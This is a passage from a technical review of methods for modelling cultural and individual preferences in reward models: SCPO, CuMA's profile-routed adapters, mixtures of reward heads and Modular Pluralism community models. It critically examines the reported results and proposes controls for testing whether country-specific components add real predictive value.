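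The proof assumes that the score changes smoothly as the weights change, that some bounded setting of the weights reproduces every user's true preferences, and that score gaps measured on a finite sample come close to their averages. It also assumes that training finds the weights that fit the labels best, which gradient descent on a large network doesn't guarantee. The theorem covers a single weight matrix, while in practice developers adapt dozens. Liu and colleagues don't have to assume that all users truly share a set of directions, because $\Sigma_{\text{tail}}$ and $b_i$ account for whatever the shared directions miss.

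### What sharing gained in the experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the method on individuals, not cultural groups. They took the five most prolific annotators from the Reddit summary data, used 5,373 training pairs and 1,238 held-out pairs for each, and put rank-32 adapters in the query and key matrices of two language models. They compared their method with a single adapter for everyone, a separate adapter for each annotator, and an earlier method by Park and colleagues that shares the first 70% of the layers and personalizes the rest.

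The method works best if training begins with a pooled phase. In one version, all the annotators' labels train a common adapter for 0.3 of the three epochs (passes through the data) before the personal factors separate. This version reached 74.65% pairwise accuracy on Llama-3 8B, against 73.25% for the best rival. On the older GPT-J 6B, a version with two pooled epochs reached 66.93%, against 66.13%. With 6,190 held-out pairs, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the lead on GPT-J could easily be chance. PAL's prototypes also barely helped on these summaries, probably because the screened annotators disagreed so little.

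Which factor the users share also matters. Earlier work on adapters for several tasks shared $A$ because the $A$ matrices tend to be more similar across tasks than the $B$ matrices. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, sharing $B$ gave higher accuracy for all five annotators on both models. Which factor cultures should share is still an open question, and a developer can settle it with little compute by training both versions.

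### SCPO: learning a country's disagreements with a global model

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCPO, a method intended to focus training on the labels that set a country apart. SCPO starts from a publicly available reward model trained on broad preference data, called the global model, and fine-tunes a copy of it for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The labels come from PRISM. The team left out the US and the UK because it considered them to represent majority opinion, and other countries because they had too few participants.

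SCPO uses the global model's scores twice. First, it uses them to filter the country's pairs. If a participant preferred $y_+$ to $y_-$, the scores give a Bradley–Terry probability $p$ that $y_+$ wins, and the filter keeps the pair only if $p$ is below a threshold $\tau$. At $\tau=0.5$, it keeps only the pairs where the global model scores $y_-$ above $y_+$. For example, it removes an Israeli participant's pair about mowing a lawn, because the global model already scores the preferred answer at 5.79 and the other at $-1.93$.

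Each remaining pair then gets a weight in the training loss:

$$W(y_+,y_-)=\min\!\big(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_+)-r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_-))/\beta},\,1\big),$$

where $r_{\text{glo}}$ is the global model's score and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how sharply the weight falls. A South African participant asked whether rich people control the government. The participant preferred an answer that called the topic complex to one that described the influence of wealthy individuals. The global model gave the preferred answer $-0.34$ and the other one 1.06, a gap of $-1.40$. So $p=1/(1+e^{1.4})\approx0.20$, and the pair passes the filter. With $\beta=1$ its weight is $e^{-1.4}\approx0.25$. (One sentence in the paper defines strong disagreement the other way round, as a high $p$, but the equations and the worked examples all follow the rule given here.)

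This weighting reverses the usual emphasis of preference training. Under the ordinary loss, the South African pair would start with a pull of $1-p$, or 0.80. SCPO multiplies that by 0.25, which leaves 0.20. The starting pull equals $p$ whenever $\beta=1$ and training starts from the global model. A pair the global model ranks slightly wrong therefore starts with a pull of nearly one half, while a pair it ranks very wrong starts with almost none.

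Oh and colleagues justify this by arguing that a larger disagreement is more likely to come from a mistaken label, while a small one reflects a subtle but real cultural difference. Some of their extreme cases do look like noise, such as an answer about cheesecake that runs on into program code. But a large disagreement can also mean that the global model is wrong. A Canadian who asked how to start learning Japanese at an advanced age preferred an encouraging answer to one that began "I am 58", as if the person asking had written it. The global model scored the encouraging answer at $-1.5$ and the odd one at 4.75. SCPO keeps this pair but gives it a weight of about 0.002, so the country's model hardly learns from an obvious correction. SCPO would also give very little weight to a strong and sincere cultural disagreement.

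### What SCPO gained

Oh and colleagues ran the method on two global models: a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the reward model of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter open model. They split PRISM's participants so that nobody supplied both training and test pairs. The paper mentions LoRA only alongside the Tülu 3 settings, so the OpenAssistant results probably come from fine-tuning the whole network. It doesn't give the LoRA rank. The table shows average pairwise accuracy over the seven countries. "Disputed pairs" are test pairs that the global model ranks the wrong way round, so its accuracy on them is zero by definition.

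| Training on the country's own pairs | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, disputed pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.55 | 0 | 62.55 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.12 | 27.37 | 62.86 |
| Filter only | 46.87 | 63.01 | 39.11 |
| Weights only | 61.13 | 18.21 | 63.01 |
| Filter and weights (SCPO) | 62.72 | 40.57 | 61.36 |
| SCPO, tuned settings | 63.42 | 28.69 | 61.79 |

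Training only on the disputed pairs produces a model that does worse than chance on the whole test set. The global model ranked every training pair wrongly, so the network learns to reverse its rankings, including many that were right. The weights limit this damage. The averages imply that plain fine-tuning preserves about 87% of the global model's correct rankings, untuned SCPO about 78% and tuned SCPO about 88%. Tuned SCPO thus does slightly better than plain fine-tuning both on the disputed pairs and on those the global model ranked correctly.

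SCPO's lead over plain fine-tuning on the OpenAssistant model is small and uneven. The untuned version is ahead in only three of the seven countries, and its average lead comes entirely from Mexico, where it scored 67.65 against 60.93. Over the other six countries it averages 61.90, below plain fine-tuning's 62.31. The tuned version is ahead in five countries, and by 1.3 points on average over all seven. However, its settings are the peaks of sweeps scored on the evaluation preferences, and the paper mentions no separate validation set, so some of that lead may come from picking the best of many tries. In the sweep over $\tau$, a run with what appear to be the untuned settings averaged 60.98, 1.7 points below the untuned version's average in the main results.

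The reported error bars come from three runs with differently shuffled training data, so they don't measure the uncertainty from having few people in the test sets. The team held out 15% of each country's participants, which would be seven or eight people from a country with 50.

On Tülu 3, where Oh and colleagues did use adapters, country-specific training barely helped. The unchanged global model scored 62.55, plain fine-tuning 62.86 and the weights alone 63.01, while the full method with the filter fell to 61.36. They suggest that the larger model overfits when the filter leaves it with fewer pairs.

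One control does support the filter. The team trained with the same weights on random subsets of each country's pairs, as large as the subset that the filter keeps at $\tau=0.7$ (58% of the pairs). The random subsets gave 60.26 on average and the filtered ones gave 63.73, with the largest gains in Mexico and Chile, so it matters which pairs remain. The threshold of 0.7 also keeps pairs that the global model already ranks correctly by a narrow margin, which probably helps the network retain what it had learned. The team describes SCPO as up to 280% more data-efficient than training on everything, but the filter needs labelled pairs, so it saves computing but not annotators' time.

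Oh and colleagues' main text and appendices don't include a model tuned on all seven countries together or a test of one country's model on another country's pairs, so they don't show whether the models learned anything about countries. Fine-tuning on PRISM pairs raised the OpenAssistant model's accuracy from 58.55 to 62.12, but that could come from learning how PRISM participants in general rate answers. The Tülu 3 results fit this explanation, since that larger model started at about the accuracy the OpenAssistant model reached after training, and then hardly improved.

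The team also used GlobalOpinionQA, Anthropic's dataset of survey answers from people in many countries. The reward model scores every answer option for each question, and the researchers compare these scores with the share of a country's respondents who chose each option. They measure similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, so identical distributions score 100%. SCPO averaged 89.68%, compared with 82.99% for the global model and 83.27% for Group Preference Optimization, an earlier method that predicts a group's preferences with a small added network.

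These averages cover only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada. South Africa isn't in the survey data, and the team dropped New Zealand and Israel because plain fine-tuning had beaten SCPO there on PRISM, although the tuned version had come out ahead in Israel. SCPO scored slightly below the global model in Australia and nine to ten points above it in each of the other three countries. The comparison leaves out plain fine-tuning, so those gains may not come from the filter and the weights at all. They could even come from the model's scores lying closer together. If the team converted scores into percentages in the usual way, closer scores give more even percentages, which often match real survey results better than a confident wrong guess does.

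### Does a culture's own adapter serve it best?

The comparisons missing from SCPO do exist for question-answering models, as opposed to reward models. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate rank-64 adapter for each of ten cultures, defined by language and region. For example, data from Iraq and Jordan stood for Arab culture, and data from Argentina and Mexico for Spanish-speaking culture. The training data came from the World Values Survey, Wikipedia articles about each culture, and NormAd, a collection of social norms and short stories that illustrate them.

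The team then tested every adapter on every culture's data. The task, which used 68,607 texts from 59 datasets, was to decide whether a text was offensive. The team measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. If the adapters had learned what is particular to each culture, each should have done best on its own culture's texts.

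With survey data alone, a culture's own adapter was rarely the best one for that culture. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it was best only for Chinese and Spanish. The Spanish adapter beat all the others on eight of the ten test sets, including Arabic, Bengali and German. On the Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter reached only 42% of the Spanish adapter's score.

Adilazuarda and colleagues also trained one adapter on all ten cultures' survey data. It averaged 34.57, against 27.98 for the ten separate adapters and 30.00 for the model with no adapter. It did better than the culture's own adapter for every culture except Greek. On the base version of the same model, which had no instruction tuning, the two approaches scored about the same, at 27.39 and 27.21.

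The adapters partly taught the model to answer in the right format, which has nothing to do with culture. The instruction-tuned model gave unusable replies to 21% of the questions without an adapter and to 11% after survey training. A country-specific reward model can also learn preferences that aren't specific to its country, such as PRISM participants' taste in length or tone. Testing each country's model on every other country's preference pairs would show how much of its gain is general.

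Adding NormAd's stories to the survey data raised this model's average F1 score from 29.61 to 40.94. (Elsewhere the paper gives 27.98, not 29.61, for what seems to be the same survey-only setup.) The adapters also became more specific to their cultures, with C-DIST rising from 0.76 to 0.89. C-DIST divides each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score that any adapter reached there, then averages the ten results.

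A high C-DIST doesn't always mean that adapters are distinct, though. Ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1, because each would tie for the best result on its own culture. On Qwen2.5-7B, C-DIST was 0.92 with survey data alone, while the average F1 score was about 48 with the adapters and 49 without them. The adapters may have had little effect on that model. A developer who uses this test on reward models should also check how often the countries' models rank the same pair differently.

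## How do routed adapters and community expert models work?

If each culture has its own adapter, the number of adapters grows with the number of cultures, each adapter learns only from its own culture's labels, and people from cultures outside the training set have no adapter. A developer can instead train a small pool of adapters that all cultures share and add a router, a small network that determines which adapters process a piece of text and how much each one counts. Two cultures with similar preferences can then use the same adapters, and one culture can use different adapters for religion and for work. LoRe's mixing weights do something similar in the last layer, but each user's weights stay the same for every prompt, while a router computes new weights for each one.

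### How CuMA picks adapters

*CuMA*, short for Cultural Mixture of Adapters, applies this idea to two open 8-billion-parameter language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The backbone stays frozen and the pool holds eight low-rank adapters. CuMA's router receives a description of the person asking as well as the text, whereas earlier mixtures of adapters, such as HydraLoRA, route on the text alone.

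That description is a demographic profile covering traits such as age, gender, country, education, religion, ethnicity and employment. A ready-made embedding model, also frozen, turns the profile into a vector $e_d$ of 1,024 numbers. Related countries or religions tend to get similar vectors, which gives the router useful information even about combinations of traits that were absent from its training data.

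At each adapted layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has a hidden state $h$, the vector that represents the text up to that point. The router joins $h$ and $e_d$ end to end and computes one number, called a logit, for each adapter:

$$s = W_r\,[h \oplus e_d].$$

The formula shows a single matrix $W_r$, but the team's implementation uses a small network with 256 hidden units. The router keeps the two adapters with the highest logits and converts those logits into weights that add up to one. The layer's output is then

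$$h' = W_0h+\sum_{i\in \text{top 2}} g_i\,B_iA_ih,\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in\text{top 2}}e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose that for a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand, the two highest logits are 2 for adapter 3 and 1 for adapter 5. These adapters get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other six adapters add nothing to the output, and training on this token doesn't change them. So a Thai respondent's answers don't overwrite what adapters used mainly by Brazilians have learned.

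Routers can easily end up sending everything to the same few adapters, which would make the pool act much like a single adapter. To discourage this, the training loss includes an extra term, $N\sum_i f_iP_i$, where $N=8$ is the number of adapters, $f_i$ is the share of selections that go to adapter $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. The term equals 1 when the router uses all eight adapters evenly and grows as use becomes concentrated. Its weight in the total loss is only 0.01.

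CuMA adapts a language model that answers questions and predicts which option a person would choose. It isn't a reward model, because it doesn't output a scalar reward. The closest it comes is direct preference optimisation, a training stage that treats an answer's gain in probability over a reference model as an implied reward. A developer could replace the output layer with a reward head and train the same routed adapters on preference pairs, but the CuMA paper doesn't test this. The resulting model would need a separate pass for each profile, as separate adapters do.

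### The "mean collapse" argument

The case for separating the adapters rests on a claim about geometry. Picture each group's preferred answers as a cloud of points in the model's feature space, with centre $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The CuMA team calls two groups "culturally sparse" if

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\gg m,$$

where $\bar\Sigma$ is the average of the two covariances and $m$ is the number of features. The left side is the squared distance between the centres, in units of the groups' own spread. With 4,096 features, the centres must be much more than 64 standard deviations apart. A typical member of a group lies about 64 standard deviations from its own centre in a space that large, so the condition means that the groups are much further from each other than their members are from their own centre.

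The single bell curve that best fits both clouds is centred at the weighted average of their centres. For example, if two equal groups are centred at $-5$ and $+5$ in one dimension, each with a standard deviation of 1, the fitted curve is centred at 0 with a variance of 26. Almost nobody holds the view at 0, where the density of real answers is less than a hundred-thousandth of its value at either group's centre. The team calls this mean collapse, where the model learns a bland middle answer that suits neither group.

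The conclusion depends on how far apart the centres are. If they are only one standard deviation apart, the two distributions merge into one with a single peak in the middle, so the average answer is also the most common one. The team supports its assumption indirectly, through the behaviour of trained models. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues is evidence against it, at least for everyday prompts.

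A single network can also learn to answer differently for different people if each person's profile is in the prompt. The proof doesn't cover that case, because it approximates the network by one bell curve. Whether one set of weights can serve many profiles in practice has to be tested experimentally.

A related result needs no large gap between groups. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that preference labels come from $K$ hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and that every group supplies at least a share $\rho$ of the labels for every prompt. They prove that a single score function has a loss of at least

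$$2\rho K\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(\bar p_k)\big]+H,$$

where $\bar p_k$ is group $k$'s average preference probability on prompt $x$, and $H$ measures the unpredictability that remains in the choices themselves. Any difference between the groups' averages makes the first term positive. In the earlier pooling example, the term is 0.036, while direct calculation puts the actual extra loss at about 0.073. A larger network doesn't remove it.

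### What CuMA gained

CuMA's main test is WorldValuesBench, a set of multiple-choice questions built from the World Values Survey. The full benchmark has more than 21 million items from 93,278 respondents in 65 countries, and CuMA uses a sample of 500,000. The model must predict a respondent's answer to a question from their profile. CuMA also reports the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the model's probabilities over the options and the distribution of human answers, where a lower EMD means a closer match. On Community Alignment, the model must predict which of four answers a person picked, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

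| Qwen3-8B | Trainable parameters | WorldValuesBench accuracy | WorldValuesBench EMD | Community Alignment accuracy | WorldValuesBench accuracy, held-out profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 31.68 | 0.3851 | 31.20 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.54 | 0.2228 | 49.50 | – |
| One LoRA, rank 64 | 0.37% | 40.06 | 0.2700 | 38.53 | 32.40 |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31% | 45.36 | 0.2793 | 52.80 | 36.24 |
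| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | 49.02 | 0.1980 | 55.40 | – |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.64 | 0.1876 | 57.20 | 48.10 |

CuMA scores best on every measure, including against full fine-tuning, which updates every weight in the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, its WorldValuesBench accuracy was 50.46%, compared with 46.50% for HydraLoRA and 34.30% for a single LoRA. It still predicts only about half of the answers correctly, probably in part because people with the same profile often disagree.

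The team offers lower entropy as evidence that CuMA avoids mean collapse. Its predictions had an entropy of 1.17, against about 1.38 for models with one shared adapter, so it spread its probability less evenly over the options. But 1.38 is almost exactly the entropy of an even split among four options (in natural-log units), so those models may have learned little. Lower entropy also isn't always better, because predictions for a sharply divided group should be uncertain. The EMD is better evidence because it compares the predicted distribution with the real one.

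Removing parts of CuMA on Qwen3-8B shows where the gain comes from. Accuracy fell from 50.64 to 47.08 when the router no longer received the profile. It fell to 44.26 when the router kept the profile but a generic instruction replaced it in the prompt. The team labels this second test "without semantic routing", although it changed the prompt. With neither the profile nor any routing, accuracy was 32.15, about the level of the untrained model. The profile therefore contributed more to accuracy through the prompt than through the router, which bears on whether a single model given the culture in its prompt could do as well. Mixing all eight adapters instead of the top two gave 48.08. Dropping the balancing loss as well as the router's profile gave 45.26.

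The team also measured how often different demographic groups used the same adapters for the same question. The overlap was 76.4% on school mathematics problems and 18.2% on WorldValuesBench, so the router evidently responds to the question as well as the person. Two groups that each picked two of eight adapters at random would overlap by 18% to 25%, depending on how one counts. On value questions, then, the average pair of groups shared no more adapters than they would by chance.

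A plot of the adapters used by 65 countries shows clusters, such as African-Islamic and Confucian, that resemble the Inglehart–Welzel map of world values. The router may have discovered shared values, or the clusters may come from what the embedding model learned about country names and religions before CuMA's training began, since that model already places related cultures near each other.

### Unseen combinations of familiar traits

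To test CuMA on new people, the team sorted the 65 countries into nine cultural clusters and withheld randomly chosen combinations of traits, such as a particular age, gender and education within one country. Models trained on the rest and predicted answers for the withheld combinations. CuMA's score fell 2.54 points to 48.10, while HydraLoRA's fell 9.12 points and a single LoRA's fell 7.66. CuMA's drop was similar across clusters, from 1.67 points in the English-speaking cluster to 2.36 in the African-Islamic one.

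The test holds out combinations of traits such as country, religion and age, rather than whole countries. A model might have trained on data from Thai Buddhists of other ages and from 55-year-olds in many places, and only had to combine what it learned. It is still unknown how CuMA would perform on a country with no training data.

The baselines' scores dropped surprisingly far, since an ordinary language model should be able to treat a 56-year-old much like a 55-year-old. One LoRA fell to 32.40, barely above the untrained model's 31.68, although it too had trained on respondents from the same countries.

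### Did the baselines have the same information?

If only CuMA received the profile of the person answering, its comparison with the baselines would mostly measure the value of having that profile. The CuMA paper doesn't state outright that the fine-tuned baselines saw the profile, but they probably did. The prompt templates for all three datasets include it, and the baselines' accuracy dropped a lot on the held-out test. A model that never sees profiles can't tell a withheld combination from a familiar one, so its accuracy should hardly change.

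The cleanest estimate of the routing effect comes from comparing two versions of CuMA. Giving the profile to the router as well as the prompt added 3.56 points. The version with the profile only in the prompt still scored 1.72 points higher than HydraLoRA, a lead that must come from other differences in design or training.

Raising the rank from 8 to 64 makes the adapters eight times larger, but CuMA's trainable share in the table rises only from 1.53% to 4.15%. This is because the share also includes the routers, whose size doesn't depend on the rank. Solving for both parts gives about 0.37% for eight rank-8 adapters and 1.16% for the routers. The router share fits Qwen3-8B if each adapted matrix has its own router. A router with 5,120 inputs, 256 hidden units and 8 outputs has about 1.3 million parameters, so 72 of them have about 95 million.

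The stated ranks are plausible. Eight rank-8 adapters have as many parameters as the single rank-64 LoRA, and the routers add three times that amount. CuMA's smaller version is therefore about four times as large as the LoRA it beats by nine points, but still smaller than HydraLoRA.

Some of the reported numbers seem to be mistakes. A single LoRA has the same Community Alignment accuracy, 38.53, on both backbones, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA, also has identical scores on both. Two different models are unlikely to produce these matches by chance. In the comparison of routing strategies, CuMA scores 52.45 on Community Alignment with Qwen3-8B, but in the main results it scores 57.20 with Qwen3-8B and 52.45 with Llama. The WorldValuesBench figures don't show these problems, so they deserve more trust.

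GPT-4o also compared CuMA's answers with the base model's. After reinforcement learning, CuMA on Qwen3-8B won 78.2% of the time on Community Alignment and 76.8% on PRISM, compared with 73.6% and 70.4% for HydraLoRA. GPT-4o had also supplied the rewards during that training, so CuMA was trained on the preferences of the model that judged it. Five researchers who checked 100 examples gave CuMA a 74% win rate and HydraLoRA 68%, but each rate has a sampling error of about 4.5 points, so the gap could be chance. The researchers also judged the answers against the World Values Survey's average profile of each culture, rather than as members of it.

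Routing slows the model down. The rank-8 version took 124.5 milliseconds to produce its first token and then generated 34.8 tokens per second, compared with 45.5 milliseconds and 44.2 tokens per second for one LoRA.

### Routers over reward heads

Two of the teams that have built routed models with an actual reward as output use linear heads instead of adapters. Shen and colleagues train $K$ reward heads together with a router that sees only the prompt. For each preference pair, the loss is

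$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+)-r_k(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the router's weight for head $k$. The model doesn't need to know who labelled which pair, because it treats the groups as hidden and infers them from the labels. A further term keeps the weights close to even so that no head takes over.

The second stage keeps the heads fixed and trains only the router on a small number of pairs that come with information about the user. If the router's weight for head $k$ is $\omega_k$ and that head gives the user's choice a probability $p_k$, the new target weight is proportional to $\omega_k\,p_k^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls the size of the step. With $\tau=1$, this is Bayes's rule for which head produced the choice. For example, if two heads start at 0.5 each and give the user's choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their target weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Shen and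 colleagues mention demographic data as a possible input for the router but leave testing it to later work.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined what such heads learn. They froze a 3-billion-parameter reward model and trained linear heads on it, along with a router that takes only the prompt as input. With the usual training, the router gave every head nearly the same weight and the heads scored answers similarly. The team then added three loss terms, which concentrate each prompt's weight on a few heads, keep overall use of the heads even, and penalise heads whose score gaps rise and fall together.

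The modified model separated preferences from Reddit discussions into four topics (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) without seeing the topic labels. Of the 50 prompts the router assigned most strongly to each head, an average of 84.8% were on that head's main topic, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary mixture. Overall accuracy fell from 72.88% to 70.18%, partly because the router often failed to send academic and professional questions to the head that judged them best.

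Separated heads were also easier to recombine. The team adapted its models to seven attributes, such as humour and scientific rigour, by updating the router on 50 preference pairs for each. Average accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.10%, while the same architecture without the extra terms gained 9.57 points and reached 53.47%. Part of the gain comes from a low starting point, since several of the attributes reverse what people usually prefer. When the team trained on a different collection of preferences, the accuracies were much closer, at 79.18% with the extra terms and 78.71% without. A simpler method that adjusts fixed weights over 20 reward models did slightly better, at 79.97%.

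As trained, these experts are described by task or topic, such as competitive mathematics, summarising a text, or legal advice, and don't represent groups of people. The router's only input is the prompt, so people in Brazil and India who send the same prompt get the same weights. Wang and colleagues didn't test cultural groups.

A developer could still reuse the heads by fitting a separate copy of the router for each country. The router's weights can't be negative, as in LoRe, so the copies could rank a disputed pair differently only if some of the heads ranked it in opposite orders. The penalty on similar score gaps encourages this, as far as the frozen features allow.

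Anyone who adapts such a model to countries will want to know what each head contributes. In *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026), Wang, Mu and colleagues show why the router's weight isn't enough. The weight reveals which prompts a head receives, not how it judges the answers. They measure a head's contribution to a decision as the weight times the size of its score gap,

$$c_k=f_k(x)\,\big|r_k(x,y^+)-r_k(x,y^-)\big|.$$

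A head's contribution is its weight times its score gap. A head with a weight of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1 contributes 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a gap of 3 contributes 0.6 and will usually decide the outcome. On Reddit data, a head and the full model preferred the same answer in 93% of the head's most typical pairs when those pairs were picked by contribution, compared with 78% when they were picked by routing weight in the same model.

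Removing a single head changed the model's choice in only about 8% of the pairs where that head contributed most. So a developer who finds that an "Indian" expert receives most prompts from India still has to check whether that expert changes any rankings, and in which direction. The team warns against inferring users' identities from the patterns that experts learn.

### Community models that advise a main model

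An expert designed to represent a group has to learn from that group's material. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) took this approach with separate language models instead of heads or adapters on one backbone. It used LoRA to fine-tune six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Three copies were trained on news, one each for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources, and the other three on social media with the same leanings. Training used next-word prediction without preference labels, so the models learned how a community writes.

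These community models work alongside a larger main model, such as ChatGPT, whose weights the team can't change. Each community model writes a short comment on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways, depending on which kind of pluralism the developer wants. The kinds follow categories that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed the same year.

In Overton mode, named after the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable, the main model receives all the comments and writes one answer that covers them. On average, only 51% of the comments were reflected in at least one sentence of the answer. Comments from models trained on social media were reflected more often (58%) than those from models trained on news (45%).

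In steerable mode, the user names a value or a group. The main model picks the community model comment that best reflects it and uses that comment to write its answer. If no community model resembles the requested group, the main model has to choose the closest comment, even if it fits poorly.

In distributional mode, the main model reads one comment at a time and gives the probability of each possible answer. The system then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population. Suppose three communities make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, and the main model gives "agree" a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 after reading their respective comments. The combined probability is $0.27+0.15+0.08=0.50$. The same method could estimate the probability that a population prefers one answer to another, but the team used it for survey and moral questions, and none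 of the models outputs a reward.

In the reported results, Overton mode covered 68.5% more of the values relevant to a situation, in relative terms, averaged over the main models. When ChatGPT had to judge whether a given value supports an action, opposes it, or could do either, steerable mode raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.0%, compared with 65.9% when it was asked to reflect diverse views. On GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey answers, distributional mode brought predictions about 15% closer to the real answers. The improvement was largest for the US (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as one would expect from community models trained on mostly American text.

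The team then trained a community model for each continent on CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultural norms. The table compares the original pool, the continental pool, and the two combined. A lower survey distance is better.

| Community models in the pool | Survey distance, Llama2-13B | Survey distance, ChatGPT | Value judgements correct, Llama2-13B | Value judgements correct, ChatGPT |
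|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six political | 0.2992 | 0.3162 | 48.3% | 73.0% |
| Continental | 0.3193 | 0.3221 | 37.6% | 60.5% |
| Both | 0.2770 | 0.3003 | 53.4% | 78.3% |

The continental models alone predicted international survey answers slightly worse than models trained on American politics. Combining the two sets worked best, but some of the gain could come from averaging comments from more models. Adding only an Asian model to the political pool reduced the distance between predicted and actual answers for Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and adding only an African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%, without making predictions worse for other countries. A developer can add a group without retraining anything else, but every question requires running every community model.

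### What has followed

Later tests have been less favourable. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built *VITAL*, a benchmark of health questions on which people's values differ, such as whether to refuse a vaccination. They tested eight main models, each with and without the usual preference training, and reused the political and cultural community models. With preference training, a simple instruction to reflect diverse values beat Overton mode on all eight models, and using no instruction beat it on seven. For Gemma-7B, responses covered 40.6% of the relevant values with the instruction and 22.2% with the community models. Distributional mode was more competitive.

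The paper says Overton mode lost on every model, but its results include exceptions, such as Llama3-8B without preference training, where Overton mode came first. The community models had not learned from health material, and their comments missed relevant points. This makes the benchmark a hard but realistic test, since users will ask about subjects that no community model has covered.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, replace the whole pool with one small model. They reward it for covering the viewpoints in a reference list and for not repeating itself. Their 3-billion-parameter model runs without any others, and its coverage was 19.1% higher in relative terms than a modular baseline's. However, it had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data used in the test. It also replaces only the Overton mode,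 so it can't give the view of one chosen group.

Other recent work has moved away from training a model per community. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes groups with population statistics, uses personas to represent several perspectives within each group instead of a single voice, and combines the personas' predictions into a distribution for the population. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) uses the community-model system as a baseline for a role-based method. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites the same system as evidence that plural outputs are technically achievable, and suggests showing users the different perspectives side by side instead of merging them into one answer.

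### Who supplies the profile

Every routed design needs some information about the people it serves. CuMA's experiments used profiles from people who had filled in a survey or joined a study. A chatbot's users may not want to state their religion and ethnicity, and a developer who guesses these from a person's language or location will sometimes be wrong. CuMA lists incomplete, inaccurate and unavailable profiles among its limitations.

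None of its tests covers a model that is trained on full profiles and then given an incomplete one. The closest is the version without a profile in the prompt, which scored 44.26, but its router still received one. A missing entry may be fairly harmless, because the embedding of the remaining entries probably stays close to those of similar people. A developer can prepare for missing entries by deleting some at random during training, so that the router learns to handle a profile that gives only an age and a country.

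A wrong profile is worse than a missing one because the router cannot detect the error. It would send a Brazilian user listed as Indian to the adapters trained on Indian respondents' data, and the output would be as confident as for anyone else. People whose profile is correct but whose views are unusual for it are also sent to adapters that don't fit them, and this is harder to notice.

Shen and colleagues' heads offer a way to correct for this, since each choice a user makes shifts the router's weights towards the heads that predicted it. A cultural reward model could start from the profile and let the user's choices gradually override it. In Modular Pluralism, the user can name the perspective they want. In distributional mode, however, the developer sets the population shares, so a community the developer leaves out has a weight of zero.

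A developer can measure how much a router depends on profiles by shuffling them among the test users. If accuracy barely changes, the router makes little use of them. If accuracy falls sharply, the drop also indicates how much a wrong profile would reduce accuracy.

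## Do culture-specific parts predict preferences better than one shared model?

Training a reward model on a country's labels usually improves its predictions of that country's choices. Some of the improvement may not be specific to the country, because the labels also reflect what everyone in the study liked and what kinds of answers they compared. Two comparisons separate the country-specific improvement from the rest.

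In the shared-model control, a developer fits one model with no group-specific part to all the groups' labels, then checks whether adding a country's part improves predictions on held-out pairs. Both models need the same backbone and equally careful tuning. Comparing against the starting reward model isn't enough, because it was not trained on any of the new labels.

In the swap test, the developer scores one country's held-out pairs with another country's part. If Brazil's part predicts French choices as well as France's own part does, neither part has learned much specific to its country. Adilazuarda and colleagues ran this test on adapters for question-answering models and found that a culture's own adapter was rarely the best for that culture.

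To be useful, a country's part has to predict that country's preferences better than both the shared model and other countries' parts. France's part could beat Brazil's on French pairs and still lose to the shared model, which learned from every country's labels. It could also beat the shared model only because the extra parameters help training in general, in which case Brazil's part would do just as well on French pairs.

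How much a country's model can gain over the shared model depends on how often the two disagree. If they rank a fraction $d$ of the pairs differently, and the country's model is right on a share $q$ of those, it is more accurate by $d(2q-1)$. With 10% disagreement and $q=0.6$, the gain is 2 percentage points. When the true gain is near zero, the measured gain has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ on $n$ independent pairs, or 0.3 points for 10% disagreement and 10,000 pairs. A test with a few hundred pairs would therefore be too small to detect most realistic gains.

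### A model that separates shared and personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues ran both comparisons on real preference data, though for individual users and not for countries. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), keeps LoRe's shared scoring directions, written here as the columns of a matrix $V$, but splits each user's weights into two terms:

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u).$$

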